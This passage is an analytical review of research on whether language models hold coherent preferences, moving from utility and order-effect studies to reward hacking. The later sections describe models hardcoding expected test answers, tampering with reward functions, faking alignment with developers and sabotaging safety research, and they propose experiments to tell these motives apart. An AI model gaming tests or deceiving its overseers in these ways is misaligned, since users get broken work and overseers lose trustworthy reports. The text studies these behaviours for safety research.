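Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

But when they offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, they found that larger models discounted the future more like people do, along a hyperbolic curve. For example, such a curve might divide each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the delay in months. $1,150 in two months is then worth $958 today, so the model takes the $1,000 now. If both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $455 and the $1,150 is worth $479, so the model chooses to wait. Once the year has passed, it switches to the $1,000, like Ainslie's drinker with the third whisky. The researchers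 always offered the $1,000 immediately, so they didn't test for this reversal, but if models applied the same curve to every date, larger ones would be more inconsistent in this human way.

### Whether the answers depend on the question

The finding that attracted the most attention was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this rate from the model's many choices between different numbers of people.

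Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When given a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair of countries.

The two results can both be true. A woman who says she has no preference between tea and coffee may still pick tea nine times out of ten when she has to choose. But such a mild preference can't explain the exchange rate, because someone who valued all nationalities equally would save ten people instead of one. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each country and did not calculate exchange rates. A more direct test would be to ask GPT-4o to choose between saving ten Americans, saving one Japanese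 person and "no preference", to see whether it still called them equal.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues gave five models survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Mazeika and colleagues also found order effects, but interpret them differently. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they cut it to $1,000. They conclude that a model answers "A" regardless of order when it is indifferent. As evidence, they show that the utility function fits much better once they average over both orders.

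I find this convincing for the car, but averaging also removes some of the inconsistency we want to measure. A booking agent that takes the first hotel listed whenever two are close in value won't average over both orders of the list, so a hotel can get the booking by paying to appear first. Such order effects were rarer in larger models, so the trend towards consistency doesn't depend entirely on the averaging.

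Rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version remained similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", or put the questions after long passages of code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) suggests that choices between pairs may be steadier than questionnaire answers because they don't require a rating scale, which models struggle to use consistently.

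### Making models do what they choose

The models in these studies made choices about hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or saving a life. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices less hypothetical by giving 20 models pairs of tasks and requiring them to start work on the one they picked. The tasks included sorting lists, answering Quora questions and doing professional work, such as an estate agent's. The most capable model, GPT-5.4, is much stronger than any that Mazeika and colleagues tested. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

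Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability. Nearly all the models most liked questions that called for the kind of text they produced when free to write anything. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear.

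Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If they are right, this counts against the idea that models simply want whatever earned them reward. But a model might also avoid tedious tasks because it was trained to avoid wrong answers. A list of 160 words to alphabetise offers more chances of a mistake than a list of 80, and nobody can mark a metaphor wrong. We would also expect a model to dislike unwelcome truths if human approval had shaped its training.

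Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and these predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

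Offering the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to how their entries were judged. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer favoured the entry written for the preferred one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to try hard, the judges favoured the result 77 per cent of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best. The sponsor did affect their work when it was going to fund something harmful. Judges preferred work written for such a sponsor to work written with no sponsor only 40 per cent of the time.

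Zhou and Ackerman's results show that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it prefers. The growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is therefore much weaker evidence about coherence than about preference consistency. Similarly, a woman might always rank cancer research above a donkey sanctuary and still run a charity marathon at the same speed for either. Her ranking would matter if she had to divide a bequest between them, and a model's ranking might matter if someone asked it to distribute aid.

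### Prices, probabilities and menus

Models seem less consistent when they have to give numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described what a person wants to six models and asked them for numerical judgements on that person's behalf, such as how much the person would pay for a flight, a flat or a hotel room. No single utility function came close to fitting the answers. The models were guessing another person's preferences, so the results don't show that their own preferences conflict. The results resemble the human findings on gambling, where people who choose fairly consistently contradict themselves when they name a price.

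In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for a probability and a decision, then look for a weighting of the possible errors that would justify the decision. Suppose a model recommends treatment whenever it thinks a patient has at least a 20 per cent chance of being ill. It is acting as if missing an illness were four times as bad as treating a healthy person, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If it then leaves a similar patient untreated at 40 per cent, no fixed weighting of the two errors fits both decisions. Wang and colleagues report that this work found only moderate consistency.

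Another approach varies only the options a model can choose from. PrefGraph's software guide, *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, reports that a language model made contradictory choices in 8 to 26 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario, even with the randomness in its answers turned off. The guide is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that a model can answer the same question the same way every time and still answer related questions inconsistently.

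Economists could make such tests more comparable with tests of humans. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes giving models budgets to spend and scoring their choices with the efficiency index that Choi and colleagues used on Dutch adults. A model can make far more of these choices than a person would tolerate.

### Three readings of reward hacking

Suppose training has rewarded a model whenever its programs passed a set of tests. A user asks it for a program that sorts dates. The model finds the test file, which has five examples, and writes a program that just returns the five expected answers and can't sort any other dates.

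The model may be seeking the score. It may be trying to finish the task by any means, with passing tests counting as finished. Or it may be repeating a habit of copying expected answers, which earned reward in training, with no further aim. All three produce the same program and earn the same reward, so this episode gives neither an observer nor the training process a way to distinguish them.

Turner addresses the confusion in a later essay, written after people asked him whether reward hacking refuted his 2022 argument that training doesn't make reward the agent's target. He thinks almost all observed reward hacking consists of unintended solutions like the five copied answers. An agent that wanted reward for its own sake would go further and try to take over the reward signal, for example by rewriting the program that calculates its score. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually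 encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

That is about one trial in 4,000, so Claude didn't have an overwhelming desire for reward. This low rate is less informative about weaker desires, because a model might also leave its reward function alone if it didn't notice the opportunity or had learned that tampering is forbidden.

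Turner also doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it seeks reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, copying how AIs talk in its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else. He considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because models are trained on text saying that clever AIs pursue reward and may come to behave that way. He also thinks developers could easily train a model to put reward first if they tried, but he predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. He would concede he was wrong if an ordinarily trained model tried to influence the reward signal itself and, across many kinds of task, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time.

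Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, takes reward-seeking more seriously. He argues that training favours any motive that leads a model to score well, and that reward-seeking is only one of several. One model might want a high score for the whole task, another might care only about the reward that follows its current action, and a third might want to be the version that the company deploys. He calls all of these "fitness-seekers". A mix of narrower motives, including the habit of copying answers, could score just as well.

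Mallen's conclusion is less opposed to Turner's than it first appears. In a related essay, Redwood Research defines a motivation as a pattern of favouring actions predicted to lead to some result, and uses this definition to predict behaviour without claiming anything about what is inside the model. Mallen also says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. He and Turner still disagree about how likely training is to produce a model that puts reward ahead of the task.

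### Changing the grader and keeping the task

A researcher could distinguish the three readings by changing what the grader rewards and keeping the stated task the same. The user still wants a program that sorts dates, but the grader now gives a point when the program fails the tests, and the model can read the grader's code. A model that seeks reward should then write a program that fails the tests.

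This doesn't distinguish a model that wants the task finished from one that is repeating a habit, since either might copy the five answers as before. Telling them apart requires a second change. The researcher could restore the original grader but use new dates in every test, so that copying the answers no longer works, and leave a finished program in a folder that the model may read but not copy from.

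| What drives the model | The grader rewards failure | The old trick stops working |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the score | It writes a program that fails | It copies the finished program |
| It wants the task finished by any means | It makes the tests pass | It copies the finished program |
| It repeats a habit | It copies the five answers | It copies the five answers and fails |

The researcher must not train the model on the new grader, or the test would measure what the model has just learned. The user should also say that the grader is faulty and that the program has to work. Otherwise, a model might write a failing program because it takes the grader as evidence of what the user wants, much as de Font-Reaulx thinks people treat their own reward signal. An honest model could also report the fault and write a working program, a response that isn't in the table. Real models will probably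 give a mix of responses, so the researcher would compare how often each one occurs.

Mallen describes a more drastic version called an "honest test". The developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it, while one that wants to be deployed should decline. The test is unreliable if the model doesn't believe the offer, which is more likely if developers have previously punished models for accepting. Mallen cautions that training against such warning signs could leave a model that is harder to catch.

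### What cheating models have done

A November 2025 study from Anthropic shows that a model that learns to reward hack can also start misbehaving in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways of cheating, using prompts or specially written documents, and then trained it on coding tasks that the company uses in practice. The model learned to cheat, but it also pretended to share its developers' aims in half of its responses and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases, though nobody had trained it to do either.

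A desire for reward doesn't readily explain the sabotage, and the effect of changing the training instructions makes that explanation even less likely. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as often but misbehaved less in other ways. The cheating earned the same reward with or without those instructions, so what the model learned must have depended on more than the reward. Perhaps a model that cheats against its instructions learns to behave like a generally untrustworthy character.

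The wider misbehaviour doesn't always appear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks, but apart from trying to succeed or earn reward when this was fairly easy, its behaviour changed very little. This is closer to seeking a high score or being determined to finish the task than to following a fixed habit, since a habit wouldn't produce new tricks.

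Cheating by the strongest models now affects measurements of their ability. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. This makes it hard to say whether more capable models cheat more. If researchers count tasks completed by cheating as successes, capability and cheating will appear to rise together even if neither causes the other.

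METR also judged that the AI agents involved in the July 2026 security incident seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how their scorer worked. An agent might study its scorer because it wants points, or because it wants to know what would count as finishing the task.

In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. This is an informed judgement, but the same pattern could arise without any change in models' preferences. Suppose two models exploit every flaw they find in a test. If the weaker one finds a flaw in 2 tests out of 100 and the stronger one in 30, the stronger one cheats fifteen times as often.

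Researchers could control for this by telling both models about the flaw and asking them not to use it. If the stronger model still cheated more, it would be more inclined to cheat as well as better at it. Researchers would then have to change the grader to find out whether the model was seeking the score itself.
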